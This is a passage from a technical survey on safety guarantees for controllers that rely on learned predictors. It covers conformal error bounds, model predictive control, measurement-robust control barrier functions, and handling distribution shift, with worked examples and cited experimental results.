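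These tools have an annual competition, which in 2026 included benchmarks named after VGG16, a large image classifier, and vision transformers, so the tools now at least attempt networks well beyond toy size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. One difficulty is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could mark both correct. The 2026 rules removed most of this ambiguity, but not for cases right on the boundary.

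For a camera, the bigger obstacle is specifying the set of images, because small changes to one photograph do not cover changes in light or weather. Some researchers therefore train a generative network to produce camera images from the state, as *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes, and verify it together with the predictor. The resulting proof is about generated images, and Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether these are a valid substitute for real ones. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) instead uses a geometric model of the image to derive certified limits on the error in estimated position and orientation. Those limits apply to a real camera only as far as the geometric model describes its images.

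### Bayesian methods and ensembles

Bayesian methods start with an assumption about the likely form of the unknown relationship and update it with data. For example, a Gaussian process assumes how quickly the output can vary with the input, and its ranges widen away from the training data. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and gives a wider range where they disagree. Neither has a guarantee like the conformal one, but both can work well. In tests by Lawal and colleagues where conditions stayed the same, the 95% ranges of a five-network ensemble covered 96% of cases on average and at least 92% on every dataset.

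All these methods did much worse outside their training conditions, for example on hotter days, at higher ship speeds or on engines with a new type of fault. Average coverage fell to 60% for the ensemble, 70% for the Gaussian process and 48% for the simplest conformal method. In one configuration the Gaussian process covered every case in the ship data, but its ranges were twice as wide as the whole spread of true values, which made them useless to a controller. On building heating data, a conformal method built on decision trees failed because trees output a constant beyond their training range. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, it predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² when the true average was 25.4. The margin added during calibration was right for the old buildings but too small for the new ones, and only 4% of the new ones fell within the predicted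 range.

The ensemble's networks did tend to disagree more where their errors were larger, though not by enough. A designer can still use this disagreement in a conformal score by dividing each error by the ensemble's spread before ranking, so that the bound widens when the networks disagree. The rank argument still holds because it applies to any score fixed in advance. Lawal and colleagues tried the same idea with a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble. When the test cases were skewed towards one end of the training range but stayed within it, this method covered 94% of cases overall and 90% in the worst group, compared with 89% and 79% for a conformal bound of constant width.

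All seven datasets were tables of measurements with at most 3,000 training rows per model, and none involved camera images or a controller acting on the predictions. The methods could rank differently for a camera on a moving car.

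## Building the error bound into the control decision

A controller can account for the error bound in several ways. The least disruptive is to leave the verified controller unchanged and give it the most dangerous state the bound allows instead of the predictor's best guess. Another is to tighten the controller's constraints, for example by requiring 1.3 m of clearance where 0.5 m would do with perfect information. The algorithm stays the same and its safety proof needs only one extra step, but a proof that it always finds an allowed action may no longer hold. A third option is to replace the safety condition with one that includes the error, which requires a new proof.

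For the braking car, changing the input and tightening the constraint have the same effect. If the distance may be wrong by up to 4 m, subtracting 4 m from each reading and adding 4 m to the required distance of 50 m both make the car brake at a reading of 54 m. The choice matters in harder problems, where the danger may be several seconds ahead or it may be unclear which state is the most dangerous.

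### Acting on the most dangerous state

The correction step that Miao and colleagues added to camera-based cruise control changes only the controller's input. It discards possible true states outside the invariant set R and ranks the rest with a risk function J. The controller then receives the input it would have received in the riskiest remaining state.

The safety proof requires J to be monotone, meaning that an action that keeps one state inside R also keeps any less risky state inside R. The action chosen for the worst state in the set is then safe for the true state, wherever in the set it lies.

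The braking car's slack s does not meet this requirement, although it seems an obvious measure of risk. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 s. A car at 5 m/s with 1 m of slack can safely cruise for one more step, which uses 0.5 m, but a car at 20 m/s with 1.5 m of slack cannot, because the step uses 2 m. Ranked by slack, the slower car is in more danger, yet it is the only one that can safely cruise. Ranking states by the slack left after one more step of cruising solves this problem.

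Steering is harder to handle. If the car may be 0.9 m left of the lane centre or 1 m right of it, ranking the possible states by distance from the centre selects the one on the right. The controller then steers left, which could take the car out of its lane if it is actually on the left. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error, so the function has not been proved monotone in every state.

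The set of possible states came from a Bayesian neural network trained on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states from three hours of simulated driving. The network's weights are drawn at random each time it runs, so running it repeatedly on one reading gives a spread of possible true states. On test data, the spread contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction rescued 33 of 45 runs. Those 33 took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect inputs, so the extra caution added little time.

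Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to non-conformance, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Almost 9% of test readings fell outside the set, so many of the successful runs must have included such readings too. Nine of the failures occurred with one of the three steering controllers, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same predictor and correction. Some controllers apparently tolerate a violated bound much better than others.

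### Tightening the constraints of a planner

A single worst-case state is less useful when the input is a forecast, because the controller must consider where a pedestrian might be at many future moments. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by repeatedly planning over a short horizon. At each step, it finds the sequence of actions that best meets its objective while satisfying all the constraints, then applies only the first action.

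Let x be the car's planned position at some future moment, Y the pedestrian's true position then, and Ŷ the forecast of Y. Safety requires c(x, Y) ≥ 0 for some constraint function c. For example, if the car must stay at least half a metre from the pedestrian, c is the distance between x and Y in metres, minus 0.5. Y is unknown when the planner chooses x, but it lies within C of Ŷ.

It also needs to know how much an error in Y can change c. The Lipschitz constant L gives this limit, because moving Y by one metre changes c by at most L. Therefore

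c(x, Y) ≥ c(x, Ŷ) − L‖Y − Ŷ‖ ≥ c(x, Ŷ) − L·C.

Let C be the bound on the prediction error and L the Lipschitz constant of the constraint function c with respect to the forecast Ŷ. If the planner enforces c(x, Ŷ) ≥ L·C, the true constraint c(x, Y) ≥ 0 holds whenever the error is within the bound, because such an error can lower c by at most L·C. For the distance constraint L is 1, so with a minimum separation of 0.5 m and an error bound of 0.8 m, the planner must keep 1.3 m from the forecast position.

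The way a designer writes the constraint affects the margin. "Distance squared minus 0.25 must not be negative" describes the same safe positions, but L is now twice the greatest distance considered. If the planner considers pedestrians up to 10 m away, L is 20 and the squared distance must be at least 0.25 + 20 × 0.8 = 16.25. The car would have to keep 4 m away, three times as far as necessary.

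Lindemann and colleagues combined this constraint with conformal bounds and proved that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the planner finds a solution at every step. The proof uses only the bounds on one-step-ahead forecasts, because the controller applies one action and then gets a new forecast. The longer-range bounds help the controller avoid situations with no safe next step, but the theorem assumes that such situations never arise.

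Their first experiment used ORCA, a program that simulates pedestrians. They trained a neural network to forecast the paths of three pedestrians over 20 steps of an eighth of a second, and calibrated it on 2,000 recorded paths with an allowed failure probability of 5%. In 498 of 500 test cases, every position stayed within the bounds computed at the start. This figure measures how often the forecast bounds held, not how often collisions were avoided. The 5% target would have permitted 25 misses, so the bounds were larger than they needed to be. Replanning at every step, instead of following the initial plan throughout, partly offset this. It lowered the average value of the planner's cost function, which penalised speed, from 414 to 367.

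In the second experiment, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It planned five seconds ahead, twice a second, and violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms their theorem, which allows five. But the runs did not meet its conditions exactly:

- The car's motion in CARLA differed from the planner's model, so the team added slack variables, which let the planner violate a constraint at a cost. (They are unrelated to the braking car's slack s.) The planner then always has a solution, but the solution need not be safe.
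- The error bound for a given number of steps ahead varied slightly with the time of the forecast, and the team used the smallest value throughout. The largest would have been the cautious choice.
- Each run lasted 60 steps, but the team divided the 5% failure probability by 30 because it had only 1,500 calibration paths. Over 60 steps, the permitted failures add up to 10%.

With one violation in 100 runs, we can still be 95% confident that this controller fails in fewer than 5% of runs in this scene. That is useful evidence, but the theorem does not explain the low failure rate.

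Later work has kept the basic scheme. Binny and Dixit reuse the theorem for road users who react to the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) replaces the single number C with a general region of possible paths and requires the constraint to hold at the worst point in that region. Its theorem also assumes that the planner has a solution at every step.

### A safety condition that includes the error

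Control barrier functions work without a planning horizon. A barrier function B(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In the simplest form of the method, the controller must keep B from falling faster than αB(x), for some positive constant α, so B can approach zero but never cross it. A safety filter enforces this by replacing an unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

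Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and can set its speed directly. If B is the distance to the wall and α is 0.5 per second, the robot's speed limit is αB. At 10 m, the limit is 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s. If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 m, a reading of 10 m could mean the robot is only 8 m from the wall, so the safe limit is 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4 m/s. The robot stops when the reading reaches 2 m, which puts it between 0 and 4 m from the wall.

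Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, gave the general version of this calculation. Write the rate of change of B as p(x) + q(x)u, where p is the change that happens without any control and q is the effect of the control input u. The ordinary condition is p(x) + q(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0. The controller knows only an estimate x̂ within C of the true state, so the measurement-robust condition is

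p(x̂) + q(x̂)u + αB(x̂) − C(L_p + αL_B + L_q‖u‖) ≥ 0,

where L_p, L_B and L_q are the Lipschitz constants of p, B and q. Moving from x̂ to the true state can lower p by at most C·L_p, αB by at most C·αL_B, and the effect of the action by at most C·L_q‖u‖. If the condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition therefore holds at the true state. For the robot and the wall, p is 0, q is −1, L_p and L_q are 0 and L_B is 1. The condition becomes −v + 5 − 2 × 0.5 ≥ 0, which again gives 4 m/s.

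The last term grows with the size of the action. When an action's effect is uncertain, a large action is riskier than a small one.

Dean and colleagues also turned the condition into a requirement on the predictor. Like the braking car's contract, this requirement gives the largest tolerable error in each state. They used these limits to work out where training images should be densest, since states with a low tolerance need more accurate predictions.

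They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch. The robust filter assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error in its run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly apply, though the Segway stayed safe. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between points on a grid, and the true constants may be larger. Each comparison shows only one run per filter.

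### What happens when the error bound is wrong

The measurement-robust condition requires a value for C. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) proposed a condition that a designer can write without one. It subtracts γ₁‖q‖ + γ₂‖q‖² from the ordinary condition, using positive constants γ₁ and γ₂ that the designer chooses. The original safe set stays invariant when errors are small, and a larger set stays invariant when they are larger. The designer needs the error bound only to calculate which guarantee applies.

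In the wall example ‖q‖ is 1, so constants that add up to 1 again reduce the limit from 5 to 4 m/s. If the true error is 3 m instead of 2 m, the robot can drive 1 m past the boundary before it stops. If the boundary is a real wall, even this limited violation is a collision, so the designer should draw the boundary some way in front of the wall.

Larger constants protect against larger errors, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, small errors in the estimate change the control action so much that the tolerable error shrinks again. Larger constants also make the system overly cautious when the actual error is small. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot meant to follow a winding path that in places ran outside the walls of a corridor. With both constants at 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path.

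*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) lets γ₁ and γ₂ vary with the state and adapts them during operation. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared this adaptive filter with several others on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle 0.25 m in radius. They ran each filter 1,000 times. At a noise setting of 0.1, every robust filter avoided all collisions, but at 0.3 the results were quite different:

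| Filter | Collisions | Failed to reach the goal in time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed constants of 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed constants of 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive constants | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Action safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for p only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
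| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that requires one action to be safe for every possible state avoids all collisions, but it is slow and sometimes gets stuck. When the vehicle may be on either side of the obstacle's centre line, passing on the left works for some of the possible states and passing on the right for others.

Rober and colleagues avoid this with a filter that takes the worst case over all possible states for p and αB but evaluates q only at the estimate, so it can commit to one side. But it guarantees safety only if a further calculation shows that the uncertainty in q was small enough for the chosen action. Their other filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that outputs the margin. It performed best overall in the simulations, but it has no formal guarantee and adds another learned component to the part of the system that is supposed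 to be trusted.

They also tried the learned filter on a four-legged robot, which underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18% and had a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned filter but collided in three of ten with the ordinary one. If the two filters were equally safe, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary filter, so the hardware result is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison does not include the filter of Dean and colleagues. Rober and colleagues note that a valid function for that filter may be impossible to find when errors are large.

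### When the margin leaves no allowed action

All these methods fail in the same way if the error bound is too large. Suppose a robot has to pass between two people who stand 2.4 m apart. If it must stay at least 0.5 m from each person, it can pass anywhere in a strip 1.4 m wide. An error bound of 0.8 m raises the required clearance to 1.3 m on each side, or 2.6 m in total, which is more than the gap between the people. The robot waits even though there is plenty of room, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. If the people are moving, waiting may not be allowed either, because one of the forecast regions may grow to include the robot's position.

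A barrier function can leave the controller with no valid action for a different reason. Take a robot that sets its own velocity and must avoid a post 0.25 m in radius. Moving directly away from the post is the most effective action, so ‖q‖ is 1, but that direction depends on where the robot is. It changes fastest at the surface of the post, where L_q is 1/0.25 = 4 per metre. With an error bound of 0.25 m or more, C·L_q is at least 1, and the penalty for any movement is at least as large as its benefit. When the reading puts the robot within C of the post, no velocity satisfies the measurement-robust condition. The robot then needs a smaller error or a different safety condition, since a better optimiser would not help.

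Actuator limits make the problem worse. If the robot at the wall stops at a reading of 2 m and the next reading is 1 m because the error has changed, the condition requires it to reverse at 0.5 m/s. A robot that cannot reverse then has no allowed action, even though it hasn't moved.

The usual practical remedy is to add slack variables. Dean and colleagues describe a version of their filter with a heavily penalized slack variable, so that the filter always returns an action close to the safe ones. They acknowledge that this version does not necessarily enforce the safety constraint. The alternative is to switch to a fallback controller.

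### Making sure that a plan remains

A planner is recursively feasible if having a solution at the first step guarantees one at every later step. Without this property, the designer can't know beforehand whether a theorem that assumes a solution at each step will apply.

The standard proof reuses the previous plan. After applying the first action, the planner can keep the remaining actions and add one more at the end. If the plan ends in an invariant set, a known controller can supply the extra action and keep the system in that set. The old plan, shifted by one step, is then a valid new plan. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses this argument with conformal bounds, which works there because the method fixes the constraints for each time step before the run begins.

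New forecasts break the argument because they change the constraints. Suppose a robot plans to finish at the 5 m mark on a path. The first forecast puts a pedestrian at 8 m at that time, with an error bound of 2 m, so the pedestrian will be at 6 m or beyond. The required clearance is 0.5 m, so the plan is allowed. A later forecast puts the pedestrian at 6.8 m, with an error bound of 1.5 m. The pedestrian could now be at 5.3 m, which is 0.3 m from the robot, so the planner rejects the plan it had previously allowed.

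Lindemann and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume feasibility because forecasts improve as the predicted moment approaches, so the bounds usually shrink. In this example the bound shrank by 0.5 m, from 2 m to 1.5 m, but the forecast moved by more than 0.5 m.

Stamouli and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the old forecasts. If both bounds are correct, the pedestrian will be at 6 m or beyond, whatever the later forecast says, and the 5 m mark is still safe. Their planner therefore accepts a position if it satisfies the constraint for any one of the forecasts made so far:

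max over s ≤ t of [c(x, Ŷ_s) − L·C_s] ≥ 0,

where Ŷ_s is the forecast made at step s, C_s is its error bound and t is the current step. A new forecast can add allowed positions but never remove any, so the rest of the old plan always stays valid.

This requires the bounds to hold at once for every pair of a forecast time and a later time. A 20-step run has 210 such pairs. Stamouli and colleagues calibrated all of them together, using each run's largest scaled error. With a 90% target, their bounds contained 973 of 1,000 test paths, compared with 984 for the earlier method, which they take as a sign that their bounds are tighter. On one test path, the earlier planner classified the target as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, which left it without a solution, while the new planner still had one.

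The guarantee holds only if the robot moves exactly as the model predicts, which was not true of the car in CARLA. The planner must also plan to the end of the mission at every step and must have a solution at the start. Lindemann and colleagues found that no such solution existed for the 30-second CARLA runs. Tighter bounds might change that, but Stamouli and colleagues tested only runs of 20 short steps. The rule also lets the planner keep using old forecasts. If a new region does not overlap an old one, at least one of the bounds must be wrong, but the planner may still rely on either.

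A controller can also plan from the start for the worst forecast error. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) first proves recursive feasibility for a planner given exact forecasts of how fast a disease will spread over its horizon. It then extends the result to forecasts with bounded errors by replacing the constraints with upper-limit versions. The safety of the current action depends only on the measured state and the current transmission rate, so a bad forecast cannot make that action unsafe, though it can leave the controller without a feasible plan later.

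## When operating conditions differ from the calibration data

A conformal bound can fail if anything distinguishes the new run from the recorded ones. The designer's options depend on why the new run is different.

### Three sources of shift

Operating conditions can differ from the calibration data because the environment changes. If a team calibrates its car in summer and drives it in winter, the summer runs are still exchangeable with one another, but the next run comes from a different distribution.

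The controller can also cause a shift, because other road users may react to the margin it keeps. The distribution of errors then depends on the conformal bound, which violates the assumption that the distribution is fixed before the bound is calculated.

An attacker violates the assumption that inputs occur by chance. Even if 99% of inputs produce errors within the bound, an attacker can search for the other 1%, so the 99% figure doesn't indicate how often an attacker will find a bad input.

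### Enlarging the bound for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the errors in operation come from a distribution no more than ρ away from the calibration distribution, and enlarges the bound so that the bound holds for every distribution within that distance. *When Environments Shift* gives the rules for enlarging the bound under several measures of distance. The simplest measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If ρ is 0.03, an event that happens in 2% of runs under calibration conditions can happen in at most 5% of runs in operation.

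The size of the bound follows directly. For 95% coverage, the error may exceed the bound in at most 5% of runs, and the shift may account for three of those five percentage points. The bound can therefore fail in only 2% of runs under calibration conditions, so the team must calibrate at 98%. In general, the rank is

⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ρ)⌉.

With 999 runs, the team takes the 980th smallest error instead of the 950th.

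When ρ reaches 0.05, the rank is 1,000, which exceeds the number of runs, so the bound is infinite. Collecting more runs would not help, because a shift of this size allows 5% of operating runs to have errors larger than any recorded one, and the data don't limit how large those errors can be. A finite bound would have to come from another source, such as the maximum range of the sensor. Stricter coverage targets require smaller shifts, and for 99% coverage ρ must stay below 0.01.

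The distance ρ measures the change in the predictor's errors, not in the conditions that cause them. Every winter image may differ from every summer image, so that the total variation between the images is 1, but ρ is still small if the errors are distributed in nearly the same way in both seasons. In other cases, even a modest change in the weather can make ρ too large for a finite bound. Suppose it rained in 1% of the calibration runs and rains in 20% of autumn runs. If the errors in rain are very different from those in dry weather, ρ can be as high as 0.19, and no finite 95% bound follows.

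A team that knows both percentages can use weighted conformal prediction instead, as long as rain still affects the predictor in the same way. The team gives each rainy run a weight of 20 and each dry run a weight of about 0.8, so that the recorded runs match the autumn mix. But only about ten of the 999 runs were rainy, and each carries 2% of the total weight, so two or three bad runs can determine the 95% bound. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues also point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) that teams usually have to estimate the weights, which can reduce coverage.

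Total variation works well for shifts that make a few runs much worse, but it works poorly for small changes to every run. If a camera mount slips and every distance error grows by 0.3 m, the total variation may be close to 1, even though adding 0.3 m to the bound would be enough to cover the change. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance covers both kinds of change by allowing every error to grow by up to ε and a share ρ of the runs to change arbitrarily. The bound is then a higher-ranked calibration error, to account for ρ, plus ε.

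### Where ρ could come from

The theorem takes ρ as given, and *When Environments Shift* acknowledges that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. A designer can treat ρ as a tuning parameter and raise it until the system performs well in tests, but then the stated probability has no firm basis. A team with several years of records could measure how much the errors changed from one season to the next and use the largest change as ρ, assuming that the next change will be no larger.

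The team can also estimate ρ from runs in the new conditions. Suppose it records 100 runs and the errors exceed the old bound in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of runs that exceed the bound is 1.6% to 11.3%, which is wider than the whole 5% allowance. With the same 100 runs, the team could instead ignore ρ and calibrate on those runs alone, using the 96th smallest error as its 95% bound. Direct calibration works with as few as 19 runs. An estimate of ρ would be most valuable with fewer runs than that, but it would then be very unreliable.

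Another approach is to choose a controller that is less sensitive to a shift. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds how much a controller's expected loss can rise when the disturbances in operation differ from those in training. The increase is at most ρL, where ρ is roughly the average distance between the two sets of disturbances and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of disturbance. With ρ = 0.2, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.6 for a controller with L = 3 and 0.2 for one with L = 1. Using the bound requires a value for ρ. The bound also covers only average loss, which a rare crash may hardly change, so it suits energy use or tracking error better than safety.

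### Generating calibration data for the observed conditions

If the new conditions are very different from the old ones, a ρ that covers the difference may be too large to be useful. *When Environments Shift* reduces the distance by generating calibration data for the conditions the vehicle observes. The method requires a measurable quantity that describes the conditions, such as traffic density or visibility. The designer collects data across a range of values of this quantity and uses it to train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. In operation, the system measures the current value, generates a set of prediction errors for it and calculates the bound from them. The model can also generate whole paths of other road users, but this takes longer.

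The guarantee assumes that the distance between generated and real errors is no more than the ρ used to enlarge the bound, and that this holds under whatever conditions are actually affecting the other road users. For example, if the system measures density but black ice is causing the strange behaviour, the generator produces data for the right density on a dry road.

The tests used ORCA, the pedestrian simulator in which Lindemann and colleagues tested ordinary conformal MPC. One vehicle had to get past two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The team created ten environments with increasing amounts of sideways obstacle movement. The measured quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The team trained the generator on data from five environments and held out the other five. The planner's target coverage was 90%.

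The paper plots the violation rates without listing them. When the planner made a single plan at the start, ordinary conformal MPC, calibrated on one fixed dataset, frequently violated the safety distance. Calibrating on generated data also led to violations when the planner made no allowance for the generator's error. With that allowance, safety was close to perfect and coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments. The differences were smaller when the planner replanned at every step, because new observations prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor. Since real controllers replan, the benefit in practice may be smaller than the comparison of fixed plans suggests.

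The method needs less data from the new conditions, but it still needs some. One version estimated ρ from runs in the shifted environment, and another calculated it from the generator's error on held-out real data. For an environment with no data, the paper proposes pooling data from the most similar known ones. This is reasonable for interpolation, and four of the five new environments lay between two that the generator had trained on. None was more extreme than the training range.

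Computing time is another limitation. Planning alone took about 42 ms per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 samples brought the total to just under 500 ms at most. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated planner acts every 125 ms. A real system might have to generate the samples less often, or in advance for a range of conditions.

### Adjusting the bound after each error

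Adaptive conformal prediction needs neither ρ nor a generator. Whenever the true value becomes known, it checks whether the last bound was large enough and updates the failure probability that it uses for the next one:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t)).

Here δ is the target, γ is a step size, and e(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers δ(t) by 0.0095, which enlarges the next bound. Each success raises δ(t) by 0.0005, which shrinks the next bound slightly. If δ(t) falls to zero or below, the bound is infinite.

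Adding up the updates over T predictions shows that the share of misses differs from δ by exactly |δ(T+1) − δ(1)|/(γT). Because δ(t) never goes far outside the range 0 to 1, this difference is at most about 95/T with the values above. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is therefore between 4% and 6%. The result requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if the conditions change abruptly.

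However, this result only concerns the average over time, so it does not rule out a crash during a few consecutive misses. Suppose the braking car makes ten predictions a second and drives into fog when δ(t) is 0.05. It may take six consecutive misses for the bound to become infinite. In those 0.6 s, a car moving at 20 m/s covers 12 m, more than twice its 5 m margin. Over an hour, six misses are less than 0.02% of all predictions. The bound may also be small when the fog begins, because in easy conditions the update rule shrinks it until about 5% of predictions miss.

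The rule also needs the true value. For a forecast five seconds ahead, that value is available five seconds later. For an estimate of the present distance, it may never be available unless the car has a second sensor. *When Environments Shift* rejects the method for safety constraints because its guarantee doesn't apply at each moment, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say the method generally fails to provide probabilistic guarantees for control.

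### Inputs chosen by an attacker

If an attacker can interfere with the input, the designer needs a limit on how much the interference can increase the error. Adversarially robust conformal prediction assumes that the increase in any run is at most M, and adds M to the error bound. Suppose the braking car's 99% bound is 4.2 m. If an attacker can add at most 0.5 m to the error, the bound becomes 4.7 m, which is still within the 5 m margin.

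M is hard to find. A neural-network verifier might be able to calculate it for small changes in pixel brightness, but the result would not cover a sticker on the obstacle or a laser pointed at the camera, because those change the image in ways the verifier did not check. The method also assumes that chance determines everything else about the run. An attacker could break this assumption without altering any image by stopping a vehicle where the low sun dazzles following cameras, deliberately producing a case that may belong to the worst 1%.

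### When the margin changes the errors

A shift that the controller causes has one advantage for the designer, who can run the new controller and observe the result. Binny and Dixit turn this into an iterative method:

1. Run the controller with the current margins, which are zero at first, and record how the other vehicles respond.
2. Calculate new conformal bounds from the forecast errors in those runs.
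3. Move the margins most of the way towards the new bounds. Moving only part of the way is called smoothing.
4. Repeat until the margins hardly change.

The aim is to reach a fixed point, where the bound calculated from the runs equals the margin the controller used in them. Suppose the bound is 0.6 m when the controller keeps no margin, and each extra metre of margin increases it by 0.5 m. Without smoothing, the successive margins are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.125 m, and they approach 1.2 m. If each extra metre of margin increased the bound by 1.2 m instead, the margins would grow without limit.

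Binny and Dixit prove convergence when the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the vehicles' paths change when the margin changes, and the second is how much the bound changes when the paths change. Under this condition, each repetition reduces the distance to the fixed point by at least a constant factor. Such a map is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point.

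Smoothing, which means moving the margin only part of the way to each new bound, can prevent some failures. If each extra metre of margin reduces the bound by 1.2 m, moving all the way makes the margin swing back and forth by increasing amounts, but moving halfway each time lets it settle. If each extra metre instead adds more than a metre to the bound, the margin keeps growing, and smoothing only slows the growth.

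The experiments simulated two or three vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. Only one vehicle kept a conformal margin in the two-vehicle runs, while all three did in the three-vehicle runs. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. The forecast bounds were allowed to fail 15% of the time with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Method | Success, two vehicles | Errors outside the bound | Success, three vehicles | Errors outside the bound |
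|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 9.6%, which is an absolute increase of 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5% to 97.0%. This required both retraining and recalibrating the predictor at each repetition. With three vehicles, recalibration alone brought the bound close to its target but did not improve the success rate.

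In the experiment with two vehicles, the bound was much too large, and the vehicle sometimes stopped in a deadlock. The same calibration gave a bound that was much too small with three vehicles, although collisions were still rare at 2.3%. A designer therefore can't correct for this kind of shift with a fixed safety factor, because even the direction of the error is hard to predict.

The three-vehicle experiment also raises doubts about convergence. When the researchers continued recalibrating without retraining, the margins began to change again, which they interpret as a sign of an unstable fixed point. A contraction cannot have an unstable fixed point, so the theorem's condition probably did not hold in this experiment. Noise may have contributed, since each repetition used only 250 runs. The success rate was highest after two repetitions, at 89.5%, and fell to 81.0% after three, so stopping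 after the third would have left a worse controller than stopping after the second.

### Keeping the guarantee across updates

The iterative method offers a guarantee only at the fixed point, but the system also has to operate safely before reaching it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this problem for control barrier functions. Their learned model forecasts how a robot will respond to its own commands, and the margin allows for errors in that forecast. Although there are no other agents, changing the margin still changes the errors, because the robot then follows different commands and goes to different places.

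They show with a small example that adding a margin can make a safe system unsafe. A robot on a line starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. The learned model has the motor's direction wrong, predicting that a command u moves the robot at speed u when the true speed is −(1 + x)u. In the calibration runs, a constant command of −0.3 moves the robot away from the boundary, so every run is safe. The recorded errors give a 90% bound of 1.34. With this margin, the safety filter requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that such a command moves the robot away from the boundary, but it actually moves the robot towards it, and every two-second run ends in a violation. The prediction error in these runs is always above 2.5, almost twice the bound.

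Engineers would notice a reversed motor in the first test, but a milder version of the same effect occurred in a simulated quadcopter. Larger margins made the quadcopter brake more sharply near obstacles, and the model was less accurate during sharp braking because it left out damping.

The solution is to treat the controller's own update as a limited attack. Let r be the current margin, q the bound calculated from runs with that margin, and r′ the next margin. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit can change the largest error in any run by at most κ. The next margin must then satisfy

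r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

With a margin of 2, a measured bound of 1.5 and κ = 0.3, reducing the margin by 0.5 to 1.5 could raise the errors by 0.15, to as much as 1.65, which exceeds the new margin. The smallest safe margin is about 1.62, because a reduction of 0.38 can add at most 0.12 to the bound of 1.5.

If κ is correct, each updated controller has a valid bound with a stated confidence, even before the margins settle. That confidence applies to each update separately. At 95% confidence, each update has up to a 5% chance of an invalid bound, and these chances add up to 100% over 20 updates, so a team that plans many updates needs a higher confidence for each. The proof that the margins settle close to a fixed point requires κ to be below 1/3.

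In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a target coverage of 90%. After 20 updates, the margin was 2.38 m/s and covered the model's error in 99.8% of 500 runs. A single calibration gave a margin of 2.25 m/s and coverage of only 66.8%. Setting each margin equal to the last measured bound gave a margin of 2.34 m/s and coverage of 87.2%. The robot avoided every obstacle with all three margins, whereas 73.8% of runs without a margin ended in a collision. The test shows that the new rule produces valid bounds, but it provides no evidence that the invalid ones were dangerous.

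### Can the sensitivities be known beforehand?

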